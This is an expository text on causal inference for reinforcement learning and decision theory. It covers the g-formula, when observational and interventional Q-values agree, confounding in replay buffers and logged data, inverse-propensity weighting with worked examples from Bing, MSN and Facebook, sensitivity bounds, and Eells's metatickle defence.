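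Plain conditioning on the plan uses the same final averages as the g-formula, E[R | x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂], but weights them by P(x₁, x₂ | a₁, a₂), which treats the later action as evidence about the earlier observation. The g-formula's weights use the probability of each observation given only what came before it. In the example, the g-formula gives the symptom a weight of 0.5 under either plan, while plain conditioning gives it 0.9 for treated patients and 0.1 for untreated ones.

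Most useful policies choose actions based on what has been observed so far. Dawid and Didelez give the example of patients on anticoagulants after a stroke, whose doctors raise or lower the dose when a blood test result falls outside its target range. To value such a policy π, one multiplies each term of the g-formula by the probabilities that π assigns to the actions, π(a₁ | x₁) and π(a₂ | x₁, a₁, x₂), and sums over the actions as well.

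Ordinary regression can give wrong estimates here even if sequential ignorability holds, a point that Dawid and Didelez credit to Robins. Suppose that some patients, chosen at random, skip the first drug, that only 20% of them get the symptom, and that the drug affects recovery in no other way. If everyone then received the treatment, 82% of the patients without the drug would recover (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90%), against 70% of those with it, so the drug lowers recovery by 12 percentage points. A regression that holds the symptom and the treatment fixed compares patients who recover equally often with or without the drug, so it shows no harm. A regression that leaves out the symptom misestimates the treatment's effect instead. The g-formula adjusts for the symptom when comparing treated with untreated patients, but still includes the drug's effect on how many patients have the symptom.

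One can also do the calculation backwards, starting from the last decision. Dawid and Didelez show that this is the backward induction of *dynamic programming*, the standard method for planning a sequence of decisions. For a patient with the symptom, treatment is worth 0.5 and no treatment 0.3, so the best policy is to treat. For a patient without it, both are worth 0.9. Averaging the best values over patients with and without the symptom gives 0.70. Treating everyone gives the same value, but treating only patients with the symptom takes half as many treatments.

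### Plans learned from an agent's own experience

An agent can make the treatment error on its own. In an example from *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020), an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy is worth 1, hugging the grizzly −0.5, and running away 0. Visiting the forest and hugging whichever bear is there is therefore worth 0.25 on average. But if the agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies, its average reward after "forest, then hug" will have been close to 1.

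If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, the mistake changes its decision. The agent should stay at home, because even the best policy in the forest, hugging only teddies, averages 0.5. If it relies on a model that predicts reward from the sequence of actions, it goes to the forest.

Rezende and colleagues trace the error to the policy using the kind of bear to choose an action when the model that learned from the results was not given this information. They call models that leave out some of the observations *partial models*, and cite MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example. Predicting from actions alone works in a deterministic environment, where the actions determine what the agent sees, but can fail when chance also affects what it sees.

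Intervening on both actions gives the correct values for the two fixed plans, 0.25 for hugging and 0 for running, but the agent can get 0.5 in the forest by looking at the bear before choosing. Rezende and colleagues therefore intervene on the policy, replacing the rule that maps observations to actions instead of fixing the actions in advance.

### Full observability and positivity

Sequential ignorability holds automatically under *full observability*, where the recorded state contains everything in the environment that influences later states and rewards, apart from fresh randomness. The behaviour policy may still depend on unrecorded factors, but these affect later states and rewards only through the actions, so they are not common causes of the actions and their outcomes.

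Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose training began with records of games between masters. Although nothing on a Go board is hidden, a program that used these records to value each move by how often the player went on to win would misjudge moves, because strong players choose different moves and also play better afterwards. The g-formula avoids this by treating the player's later moves as actions that the new policy sets. The opponent's replies are still a problem if strong players tend to meet strong opponents and the records don't show how strong those opponents were.

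It is also hard to tell from data whether a state is complete. Reinforcement learning usually assumes the *Markov property*: the future depends on the past only through the current state. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an environment with hidden common causes that has this property both in passive records and under intervention, so checking for it would not reveal that the state is incomplete. The state and action in their example are each 0 or 1. An agent relying on the passive records would always pick the action that differs from the state, although the best policy is always to pick the one that matches it.

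Full observability doesn't remove the need for positivity either. Suppose the doctors had treated every patient with the symptom. The records would include no untreated patients with the symptom, so the recovery rate if nobody received treatment could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, depending on how many patients with the symptom would have recovered untreated. The agent could still estimate the value of treating everyone, because evaluating a plan requires positivity only for the actions the plan might take in the histories it might reach.

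Positivity can hold over many steps and still be of little use. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of ten steps, only about one record in 1,000 follows any given plan to the end.

### What a policy's own records show

Estimating the average reward of the policy that produced the data requires none of these conditions. In the treatment example, 690 of the 1,000 patients recovered, so the estimated recovery rate under the doctors' policy is 69%. This estimate would be sound even if the doctors had relied on hunches that nobody recorded, because the records are the results of their policy in use. It applies to new patients as long as they resemble the old ones and the same doctors keep deciding with the same information.

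Estimating the value of each action correctly does require sequential ignorability. If a learner cannot see the symptom, it values treatment at 0.54 and no treatment at 0.84. As in the smoking town, these wrong values still average to the correct figure, 0.69. But a learner that acted on them would stop treating people, and the recovery rate would fall to 60%.

This matters because most learning programs use action values to improve their policies. *Policy gradient* methods make an action more likely if its *advantage*, its value minus the policy's average, is positive. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that confounded advantages push a policy towards imitating successful behaviour policies instead of towards the best actions. In the treatment example, they would push it towards a policy worse than the doctors' own, because not treating would have an advantage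 of +0.15.

Schulte and Poupart list on-policy learning as one of the settings where conditioning is safe, because the agent evaluates the policy that produced the data. For action values, this holds only if the learner conditions on the inputs the policy used. For example, a program could run a policy on camera images but estimate action values from a short list of coordinates. Its learning would be on-policy, but its action values could be as wrong as those of a learner that never observed the symptom.

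### Agreement of Q-values

In reinforcement learning, the usual measure of an action in a sequence is its *Q-value*, the expected total reward from taking the action now and following a given policy π afterwards. The *Bellman equation* defines it step by step. With h for the history, r for the immediate reward, x′ for the next observation, and h′ for the history once it includes a and x′,

Q(h, a) = E[r | h, a] + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | h, a) V(h′),

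V(h′) = Σ_a′ π(a′ | h′) Q(h′, a′).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Replacing a with do(a) in the reward and in the probability of the next observation gives the interventional Q-value.

Schulte and Poupart prove that the observational and interventional Q-values are equal if the learner observes every cause of the behaviour policy's actions. They also show that, leaving aside redundant causes, this condition holds exactly when the learner could execute the behaviour policy. If positivity holds, the equality applies to the Q-values of any policy π that uses the learner's observations, including untried policies.

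The proof applies the one-decision result at every step. Suppose the process ends after step T. At that step, the Q-value is the expected immediate reward, which is the same under conditioning and intervening. Now suppose the Q-values agree at step t + 1 for every history. The values V(h′) then agree too, because they average those Q-values with the same weights π. The expected immediate reward and the probabilities of the next observation at step t also agree, by the one-decision result. Everything on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is therefore the same, so the Q-values agree at step t. Repeating this argument back to the first step shows that they agree at every step. If the process never ends but rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the two Bellman equations have the same terms and only one solution, so the Q-values again agree.

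The history grows with each step, so Schulte and Poupart replace it with the agent's current observation and its *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state of what the agent cannot see. The belief state summarises what the agent can infer about the present from the past, and the agent updates it after every action and observation.

The hockey example becomes a sequence of decisions if a player near the goal can also pass, after which the team keeps the puck half the time. For a player who knows they are healthy, shooting is worth 1/2. Passing is worth 1/4, because it gives a 1/2 chance of being in the same position again, where shooting is worth 1/2. Conditioning and intervening give the same value for each action.

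The coach, who can't see the player's health, evaluates a policy of shooting half the time whenever the player is close. If the coach uses the conditional value of 1/2 for a shot, the policy's value V satisfies V = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × V, since a quarter of the time the player passes and the team keeps the puck. This gives V = 1/3. If the coach uses the interventional value of 1/4 instead, V = 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × V, which gives V = 1/6. Both calculations leave the coach's estimate of the player's health at 1/2 after a pass. Using the conditional value for a shot therefore also doubles the estimated value of passing, even though the coach correctly estimates how a pass affects possession.

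### From online learning to executable policies

Schulte and Poupart first presented this result as a claim about online learning. In their 2024 version, they argue that conditional probabilities are causal whenever an agent learns from its own interaction with the environment. Their argument has three steps. An online agent collects its data with a policy that has the same observations as the policy it is learning, a condition they call *observation-equivalence*. The agent therefore observes all the causes of the actions in the data, so conditioning and intervening agree. They support the first step by saying that an agent is "transparent to itself", so it is aware of what causes its own actions.

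Schulte and Poupart still used observation-equivalence in their talk, but they had changed the title from a claim that online learning is causal to the question of when reinforcement learning should use causal reasoning. In the 2025 journal version, they replaced observation-equivalence with executability. Common settings that meet the condition now include online exploration and on-policy learning. Common settings that fail it include offline learning with a partly hidden state, and imitation of a demonstrator who observes more than the imitator.

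The newer condition is closer to what the proof uses. Observation-equivalence requires the learner and the behaviour policy to have the same observations, but the proof only requires the learner's observations to include the behaviour policy's. For example, a program with a camera and a radar can learn from the records of an older controller that used only the camera, if the records contain the camera images. The program and the controller are not observation-equivalent, but the program could execute the controller's policy.

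Showing that an agent learned online would be enough under the 2024 claim, but the 2025 condition requires knowing what influenced the actions and whether the learner has that information.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a version of the online claim that makes this explicit. If an agent sets its actions by a policy with a given list of inputs, sequential ignorability holds in the resulting data for learners that have those inputs. The agent can then use data from one of its policies to evaluate another. The theorem assumes that the policy actually determines the actions and that its inputs are in the data.

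### Is an agent transparent to itself?

To be transparent to themselves, a person would need insight into their own motives, and whether people have that insight is a question for experiments. A program mostly needs to record the inputs to its policy, since the learner doesn't need to know how the policy weighs them. But the part of a program that acts is often separate from the part that learns, and the two may not have the same information.

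Many programs store past situations, actions and rewards in a *replay buffer* and learn from them later. If the buffer omits one of the policy's inputs, perhaps to save space, and that input also affects the reward, it becomes a hidden common cause of the action and the reward. A program that chose treatments based on patients' symptoms but stored only the treatments and recoveries would learn the values 0.54 and 0.84 from its own decisions.

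One remedy is to store every input. Rezende and colleagues offer a less demanding one, which relies on designers' control over how the agent computes its actions. The designers pick a quantity that lies between the agent's internal state and its action, and give it to the model. Given that quantity, the action carries no further information about the internal state. One such quantity is the policy's probability of treating a patient, which was 0.9 for patients with the symptom and 0.1 for the others. Comparing treated with untreated patients at each of these probabilities again gives 70% and 60%.

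A buffer can also mix data from many versions of a policy as the program improves. This does no harm if the environment stays the same, but it can mislead the program if the environment changes. Suppose a program gradually switches from one advertisement to another that is no better. It shows the first to 80% of viewers in November and the second to 80% in December, and the share of viewers who buy rises from 2% to 4% because of Christmas. With equal numbers of viewers in each month, the pooled purchase rate is 2.4% for the first advertisement and 3.6% for the second. The month influences both which advertisement is shown and whether viewers buy, so the program has to condition on it. Other agents that are learning at the same time can change an environment in the same way. In *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Briglia calls full observability, on-policy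 interaction and online learning restrictive conditions, and sees confounding as a problem when they don't hold, especially with several agents.

A similar problem arises when an agent acts on something it remembers. A driving program may slow down because of a sign it passed a minute ago. If it learns from ten-second clips of its own driving, most clips in which the sign influenced its speed won't show the sign. Dropping the past is safe if the current state contains everything that matters for the future, but Xu, Maasch and Gan point out in *Integrating Causal DAGs in Deep RL* that the raw variables in real applications often don't form such a state. Their method uses a causal graph of the observed variables over time to build the smallest state with the Markov property, so it depends on having the right graph.

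Forgetting can cause errors even without a hidden common cause. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose each of two actions and gets a reward of 1 if they match. If it forgets its first action, either second action has an expected reward of 1/2, whether the agent conditions on it or intervenes on it. But a plan to choose heads both times always gets a reward of 1. Both calculations miss this because they average over first actions that the plan would have replaced. The learner therefore needs to remember earlier actions and observations that still affect the reward, even if the behaviour policy ignored them. In Schulte and Poupart's proof, the belief state keeps this information.

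Human overrides violate the premise more directly, because the program no longer determines its own actions. Suppose a self-driving car's program always chooses to drive on at a certain crossing. On 10% of occasions, its sensors miss a hazard, and driving on would always cause an accident. A safety driver sees every hazard and brakes, which prevents the accident 80% of the time.

| | Accident rate when one sees the action | Accident rate when one sets the action |
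|---|---|---|
| The car drives on | 0% | 10% |
| The car brakes | 20% | 2% |

A program that learned from the car's movements would conclude that braking is dangerous. Leaving out the occasions when the safety driver took over would not help, because those are the ones with hazards, and driving on would still appear perfectly safe. If the program recorded its own commands instead of the car's movements, it would find that the command to drive on leads to an accident 2% of the time. This is correct as long as the safety driver stays in the car, but the rate would be 10% without one.

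The same problem arises if a supervisor with better sensors chooses some of the actions during training. The program still learns online, in its own body or vehicle, but it could not execute the policy that produced the data. If the supervisor takes over at random moments, unrelated to what the extra sensors detect, the program can discard the supervisor's actions and learn from its own, as long as it allows for any effect those actions had on the situations that followed.

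## Logged data from known policies and from real systems

A *logging policy* is a behaviour policy whose actions someone recorded for later learning. Companies that run recommendation or advertising programs usually write the logging policy themselves, so they know the rule that produced each recorded action. Whether that knowledge helps a learner depends on what the log contains.

If the log contains every input the policy used, a learner can condition on those inputs, and the observational and interventional values agree by design. Randomised trials work this way. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) note that a trial's treatment probabilities are a known function of its recorded variables, which include all those that were used to assign treatment and might affect the response.

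Logs often omit some of the inputs a program used to choose its actions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an earlier agent acted on a recorded context and a hidden factor, and a new policy must use the context alone. If the hidden factor also influences the reward, conditioning on the action generally gives the wrong values. But if the program logged the probability with which it chose each action, a learner can still recover the interventional value by using those probabilities to weight the records. If the log omits both the hidden factor and the probabilities, the learner may be unable to recover that value even with the program's code.

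| What the log contains | Does conditioning give the interventional value? | Does weighting? |
|---|---|---|
| Every input the policy used | yes | yes |
| Only some inputs, but the choice probabilities | not in general | yes |
| Only some inputs and no probabilities, though the code survives | not in general | not in general |

Every "yes" also assumes positivity.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

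The *propensity* of an action is the probability with which the logging policy chooses it in a given case. To value action a by *inverse-propensity weighting*, take the records in which the policy chose a, divide each reward by its propensity, add up the results, and divide by the total number of records, including those with other actions. For n records with actions aᵢ, rewards rᵢ and propensities pᵢ, the estimate is

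(1/n) Σ_i 1{aᵢ = a} rᵢ / pᵢ,

where 1{aᵢ = a} is 1 if record i has action a and 0 otherwise.

To see why this works, let c stand for everything the policy used, whether or not it is in the log. The propensity is then P(a | c), and the expected value of the estimate is

E[1{A = a} R / P(a | c)]

= Σ_c P(c) P(a | c) E[R | c, a] / P(a | c)

= Σ_c P(c) E[R | c, a]

= Σ_c P(c) E[R | c, do(a)]

= E[R | do(a)].

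The propensity cancels in the third line, so it must be above zero for every c that can occur. The fourth line holds because c includes all the parents of the action, and the last line holds because setting the action doesn't change c. To value an action in a particular situation x, the learner uses only the records with that x.

The table for the smoking town used the same calculation, dividing the town's shares by each group's chance of smoking. Weighting applies it to one record at a time, so the learner needs to know each person's chance of smoking but not their gene.

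Suppose a program sees a fair coin, u, that its log leaves out. The reward is 1 for heads (u = 1) and 0 for tails (u = 0), whatever the program does. It picks action 1 with probability 0.9 on heads and 0.1 on tails, and otherwise picks action 0. In 1,000 rounds, we would expect:

| Coin (not logged) | Action | Reward | Rounds | Logged probability | Rounds divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
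| Heads | 1 | 1 | 450 | 0.9 | 500 |
| Tails | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Heads | 0 | 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Tails | 0 | 0 | 450 | 0.9 | 500 |

Conditioning gives action 1 a value of 450/500 = 0.9 and action 0 a value of 50/500 = 0.1. Weighting gives each of them 500/1,000 = 0.5, which is correct because neither action affects the reward. Logging the probabilities does not correct the conditional value for action 1, which stays at 0.9 however many rounds the program plays.

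The weights have to be the program's own probabilities, given everything it saw. An analyst who looked only at the actions would estimate that the program chooses action 1 half the time. That gives 450/0.5 = 900 out of 1,000, so the estimate is 0.9 again.

If the log contains only actions and rewards, the analyst can't determine the value of action 1, even with the code. The code shows how the program responds to the coin but not how the coin relates to the reward. If the coin were irrelevant to the reward, and action 1 were rewarded 90% of the time and action 0 10% of the time, the code and the log would look the same, but the value of action 1 would be 0.9 instead of 0.5. The analyst could tell the two cases apart if the log also included the probability of each chosen action. With an irrelevant coin, 405 of the 450 rounds in which the program chose action 1 with probability 0.9 would be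 rewarded, as would 45 of the 50 in which it chose action 1 with probability 0.1. The weighted value would then be (405/0.9 + 45/0.1)/1,000 = 0.9.

An analyst can sometimes reconstruct a policy's action probabilities afterwards. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) did this for a Japanese fashion website in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. They ran simulations with the parameters the site's recommendation policy had used, which was possible only because those parameters had been kept.

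The same log can also be used to value policies that nobody has run. For a policy π that uses only the recorded situation, one multiplies each reward by π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/pᵢ. For a sequence of decisions, the multiplier is the product of the ratios from all the steps.

Small propensities make these estimates unstable, since a record with a propensity of 0.001 counts a thousand times. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) therefore drops records whose weights exceed a limit. This biases the estimate, but one can bound the bias if the reward has a known range.

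The weights also provide a partial check on the log. For each action, they should add up to roughly the number of records, as they do in the coin example. If the program had always picked action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails, every logged probability would be 1. The weights for action 0 would then add up to only 500, which would show that action 0 had no chance of being picked in half of the rounds. But the check doesn't catch the analyst's mistake of dividing by 0.5, because those weights also add up to 1,000.

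### The balancing property

Weighting works without the hidden inputs because they add no information about the choice once the propensity is known. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved this for two treatments, defining the propensity as the probability of treatment given the recorded variables. Their proof also works if all of a policy's inputs, c, replace the recorded variables.

Let p = P(a | c). Since c determines p, adding p to c changes nothing:

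P(a | c, p) = P(a | c) = p.

If we know only p, we average over all the inputs that lead to it:

P(a | p) = E[P(a | c) | p] = p.

The two probabilities are equal, so the action is independent of the policy's inputs given the propensity p. Once we know p, learning whether the policy takes the action therefore tells us nothing more about those inputs, which are the action's hidden causes.

For example, suppose a hospital's program gives a treatment with probability 0.8 to 150 frail patients and, for different reasons, to 50 patients with a fever. It treats about 120 frail patients and 40 feverish ones, and leaves about 30 frail patients and 10 feverish ones untreated. Frail patients make up about 75% of both the treated and the untreated patients, so someone who knows only that a patient's probability was 0.8 learns nothing about frailty from seeing whether the program treated them.

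A learner can therefore treat p as part of the situation. The gap formula then gives zero, because the action carries no information about the hidden inputs, and

E[R | x, p, a] = E[R | x, p, do(a)].

This is why comparing patients with the same treatment probability gave the right recovery rates in the replay-buffer example.

However, many logs keep only the probability of the action the program chose. That is enough for weighting, which gives all other actions a weight of zero, but not for comparing actions among records with the same probability. In the coin log, the records marked 0.9 are the heads rounds with action 1 and the tails rounds with action 0. Among these, action 1 is always rewarded and action 0 never is. Among the records marked 0.1, the reverse is true. In both groups the action reveals how the coin landed, because the recorded probability depends on which action the program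 took.

The learner should instead group the rounds by the probability of action 1, whichever action the program chose. With two actions, it can find this probability by subtracting the logged probability from 1 in rounds where the program chose action 2. With three or more, the program has to log the probability of every action the learner compares.

Researchers often estimate a propensity from whatever variables they have. The estimate balances those variables, but Rosenbaum and Rubin acknowledge that other variables may also have influenced the treatment. An estimated propensity therefore does not protect against hidden causes, unlike a probability that the policy computed from all its inputs.

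### How logs go wrong

A company can know its policy exactly and still keep a misleading log. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft system that chose news stories for the MSN homepage, among other uses. It recorded the situation, the action and its probability at the moment of each decision, and added the reward later. They built it this way because they had seen logging errors. Editors sometimes overrode the program's choice of story, and the log then paired the editors' choice with the probability of the program's choice. In other cases, a separate process updated a reader's browsing history after the decision, so the log no longer showed the history the program had used.

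They measured the damage by introducing such errors into one day of MSN data. They trained a policy on a randomly chosen 80% of the data and compared its estimated performance there with its estimated performance on the remaining 20%. With correct data, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

| Error in the training data | Factor by which the two estimates differed |
|---|---|
| Overrides recorded for 10% of the actions | 3.0 |
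| Browsing history reset in 20% of the records | 1.2 |
| Readers' demographic details deleted | 2.4 |
| An input that reveals which action the program chose | 8.7 |

The last error resembles grouping the coin rounds by the probability of the chosen action, because in both cases the learner conditions on something that depends on the choice.

### Tests of weighting in real systems

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* reports a direct test of weighting on Microsoft's search engine Bing. The experiment varied "reserves", thresholds that control which ads appear prominently above the search results. For five weeks, Bing multiplied these thresholds by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, on each of 22 million result pages. The researchers weighted the records to predict what would happen if the thresholds were lower. In a second random sample of the same size, the thresholds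 were about 18% lower. The predictions for prominent ads, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the measurements from this second sample.

Users' search intent affected their clicks and was never observed. This did not bias the estimates, because intent had no influence on the random multiplier. But the test assigned individual pages at random, regardless of who was searching, so it could not show how users or advertisers would react over months to a permanent change. The estimates also became much less certain for thresholds outside the range the program had tried.

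Inverse-propensity weighting can be right on average but too imprecise to use. Over seven days in 2019, the fashion website studied by Saito and colleagues randomly alternated between two policies, one that recommended items uniformly at random and one that favoured items with a good record. In the largest campaign, users clicked on 0.35% of the random policy's recommendations and 0.50% of the other policy's. Saito and colleagues used weighting to predict the random policy's click rate from the other policy's log. With 300,000 records, its typical error was about 0.05 percentage points. With 10,000 records, it was 0.19 points, more than the difference between the two policies' click rates.

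An ordinary model that predicted clicks from the user and the item had about twice the error of weighting in the larger sample, but less than half its error in the smaller one. The choice probabilities were known, so these errors are little evidence about hidden causes.

### Comparisons where the probabilities are unknown

Most logs of human behaviour don't record the probability of each choice, so researchers adjust for whatever they can measure. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested how well this works using 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, with about 7.9 billion user observations. In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided the target audience into a test group, which could see the ad, and a control group, which could not. Typically, 77% of the test group saw the ad. Who saw it depended on how often they used Facebook and on auctions that favoured people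 likely to respond.

The researchers calculated the ad's effect from the experiment. They then ignored the control group, as if there had been no experiment, and compared people in the test group who had seen the ad with those who had not. They adjusted in two ways for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of how each person would respond. Propensity matching compared people with similar estimated chances of seeing the ad. Double machine learning combined these estimates with a model that predicted the outcome.

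The table shows the median *lift*, which is the percentage by which the ad increased an outcome among people who saw it.

| Type of outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Errors of this size can change decisions. If an ad had to raise purchases by 10% to pay for itself, the typical campaign would lose money, but an advertiser using either method would conclude that it was worth running.

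Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook's engineers can read the code that runs the auctions, but platforms typically don't keep the details of each auction needed to work out a person's chance of seeing an ad. Gordon and colleagues point to a study by Tunuguntla (2021) that had these details because its author had built a bidding platform. The study's estimate of the effect of the advertiser's bids matched the result of an experiment.

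Adjustment worked much better in another study on Facebook. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, asked how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. Friends tend to have similar interests, so they might share the same links anyway. In an experiment with 220 million observations, Facebook hid some of these posts at random. People shared a link 0.130% of the time if they saw the friend's post and 0.019% if Facebook had hidden it, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

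Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million observations of people who, for reasons unrelated to the experiment, had not seen a friend share the link.

| Adjustment | Estimated ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | about 22 | 231% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All 3,719 variables | 7.4 | under 10% |

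The last estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. Most of the improvement came from adjusting for past sharing from the same website, a close proxy for the hidden cause, interest in what the site publishes. The number of variables seems to matter less than whether they capture what influenced both exposure and outcome, since Gordon and colleagues had even more variables and got much worse estimates. Eckles and Bakshy caution that the method may not work for new or rare behaviour, where no such history exists.

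The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured as a difference between two probabilities or as their ratio. The difference is what matters for an agent that maximises expected reward. In the experiment, seeing the post raised the chance of sharing by 0.111 percentage points. The unadjusted comparison gives 0.126, which is only 13% too high, because people rarely share a link without seeing a friend's post.

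These comparisons measure average effects among people who saw the ad or post, so errors for different kinds of people could cancel out. A company that hasn't run an experiment also can't use them to determine whether its own log is more like the sharing data or the advertising data. Gordon and colleagues studied large US campaigns by advertisers that had chosen to experiment, and they warn against assuming that other advertisers are similar.

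*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) considers a company that randomly assigns a small share of its website's users to a new recommendation policy while everyone else keeps the old one. The old policy still largely determines what is popular and what data the system collects, which typically puts the new one at a disadvantage. The test correctly estimates the effect of switching a few users, but the company wants to know the effect of switching all of them, which could be different.

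### Bounds when hidden causes remain

If a log has neither the policy's inputs nor its probabilities, a learner may still calculate a range that contains the interventional value. In the coin log, action 1 paid off in 450 of the 500 rounds in which the program took it. In the other 500 rounds, it would have paid off somewhere between 0 and 500 times. Its value therefore lies between 450/1,000 = 0.45 and 950/1,000 = 0.95. By the same reasoning, the value of action 0 lies between 0.05 and 0.55.

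To narrow these ranges, one has to limit how strongly hidden causes influenced the choice. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Tan introduced in 2006. The model is about odds, meaning the probability of an action divided by the probability of not taking it. It assumes that knowing the hidden cause u would change the odds of the action by at most a factor of Λ:

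1/Λ ≤ (odds of a given x and u) / (odds of a given x) ≤ Λ.

If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the coin example, the odds of action 1 are 1 overall, 9 on heads and 1/9 on tails, so the true Λ is 9.

Suppose an analyst who doesn't know this assumes that Λ = 2. The odds of action 1 in any round are then between 1/2 and 2, so its probability is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the correct weight for a round with action 1 is between 1.5 and 3. The weights of these 500 rounds must also add up to 1,000. The value is lowest when the 50 unrewarded rounds have the maximum weight of 3, for a total of 150. This leaves 850 for the rewarded rounds, so the value is 0.85. The value is highest when the unrewarded rounds have the minimum weight of 1.5, for a total of 75. This leaves 925 for the rewarded rounds, so the value is 0.925.

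| Assumed Λ | Value of action 1 | Value of action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.85 to 0.925 | 0.075 to 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.70 to 0.94 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.50 to 0.944 | 0.056 to 0.50 |
| No limit | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

For any Λ below 9, the whole range for action 1 lies above the range for action 0. An analyst who was sure that Λ was at most 5 would therefore conclude that action 1 is better, although the actions are equally good. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when its range is narrow and collecting more informative data when the range is wide. But a narrow range is only as trustworthy as the assumed limit on Λ, which the analyst cannot confirm from the log.

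The decision-maker usually sets the limit Λ by judgement. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* suggests checking it against other evidence where possible. In a US study of job training, a lottery decided who was eligible, but eligible people could choose whether to enrol. The lottery gives bounds on the effect of training without any assumption about Λ. One can then find how large Λ must be before the model's bounds are wider than the lottery's.

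Uncertainty about hidden causes grows quickly over a sequence of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that limit the odds ratio at every step. If a policy appears to choose each of two actions half the time, the weight is 2 for one step and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten. If hidden causes could double or halve the odds at each step, the correct ten-step weight for a single record could be anywhere from 1.5¹⁰, about 58, to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The range for the policy's overall value is less extreme because the weights also have to add up correctly. The survey reports a method that finds the narrowest range the data allow, assuming the hidden cause at each step doesn't depend on earlier steps.

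A cautious learner can use such ranges to decide whether to adopt a new policy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* suggests doing so only if the lower end of the policy's range exceeds a set threshold. The ranges can also speed up later experiments, because a learner can skip any action whose highest possible value is below another action's lowest. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), who gave ranges computed from confounded records to programs that then learned by trial and error. The programs learned much faster when the ranges were informative, and otherwise performed like standard programs that started without records.

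## The argument that self-knowledge removes medical Newcomb correlations

Most evidentialists want to say that smoking is rational in the gene example, so they need conditioning to give that answer. Eells (1982) argues in *Rational Decision and Causality* that it does. He holds that EDT recommends the same choices as CDT, in medical cases and in general.

The simplest *tickle defence* relies on a felt sign of the common cause, such as a craving. Not every common cause produces a feeling, so Eells relies on what he calls a *metatickle*, a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Every rational agent has beliefs and desires, whatever it feels.

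### The premises and the derivation

Eells's first premise, which Huttegger quotes, is that the common cause leads a rational person to smoke by giving that person beliefs and desires that make smoking the best option, and that the agent believes this. The second premise is that the agent knows its own beliefs and desires. Eells concludes that the act gives the agent no further information about the disease.

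To derive this, let R be the agent's beliefs and desires, a the act, and g whether the agent has the gene. If the gene influences the act only through R, then

P(a | R, g) = P(a | R).

By Bayes' rule, the act then carries no information about the gene once R is known:

P(g | R, a) = P(a | R, g) P(g | R) / P(a | R) = P(g | R).

Since smoking is harmless in the example, the risk of cancer depends on the gene and not on the act. Therefore

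P(cancer | R, a) = Σ_g P(cancer | R, g) P(g | R, a)

= Σ_g P(cancer | R, g) P(g | R)

= P(cancer | R).

By the second premise, the agent already knows R, so it estimates the risk of cancer as P(cancer | R) whether it smokes or not. Smoking therefore has a higher expected value than not smoking, and the difference is the value of the pleasure it gives.

This argument is a case of the result about agents who observe the parents of their action. Under the first premise, R is the only parent of the act, apart from harmless noise, and under the second, the agent observes R. The equation P(a | R, g) = P(a | R) depends on the causal graph having no arrow directly from the gene to smoking.

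Eells's 1982 argument also assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from one another. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended EDT without this assumption, relying on claims about rational deliberation instead of causes. Such an argument could work because, if nothing except R and chance influences the choice, then, given R, the choice is independent of everything it doesn't affect, including a cancer that is already on its way.

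The division by P(a | R) requires this probability to be positive, which is not guaranteed here. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, summarises Eells as holding that a rational agent's choices are functions of its beliefs, desires and deliberation alone. An agent that knew all three could work out what it was going to do. The other act would then have a probability of zero, and its conditional value would be undefined. The defence therefore works only if the agent knows what it wants but has not yet worked out what it will choose.

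### A craving that carries the gene's influence

Suppose that the smoking gene works by producing a craving. In the town, 90% of carriers and 10% of others feel it. Of the people with the craving, 87.5% smoke, and of those without it, 12.5% do, whether or not they have the gene. This again makes 80% of carriers and 20% of others smoke. In a larger town of 8,000 people with the same rates, the counts are:

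| | People | Cancers | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smoke | 3,500 | 1,610 | 46% |
| Craving, abstain | 500 | 230 | 46% |
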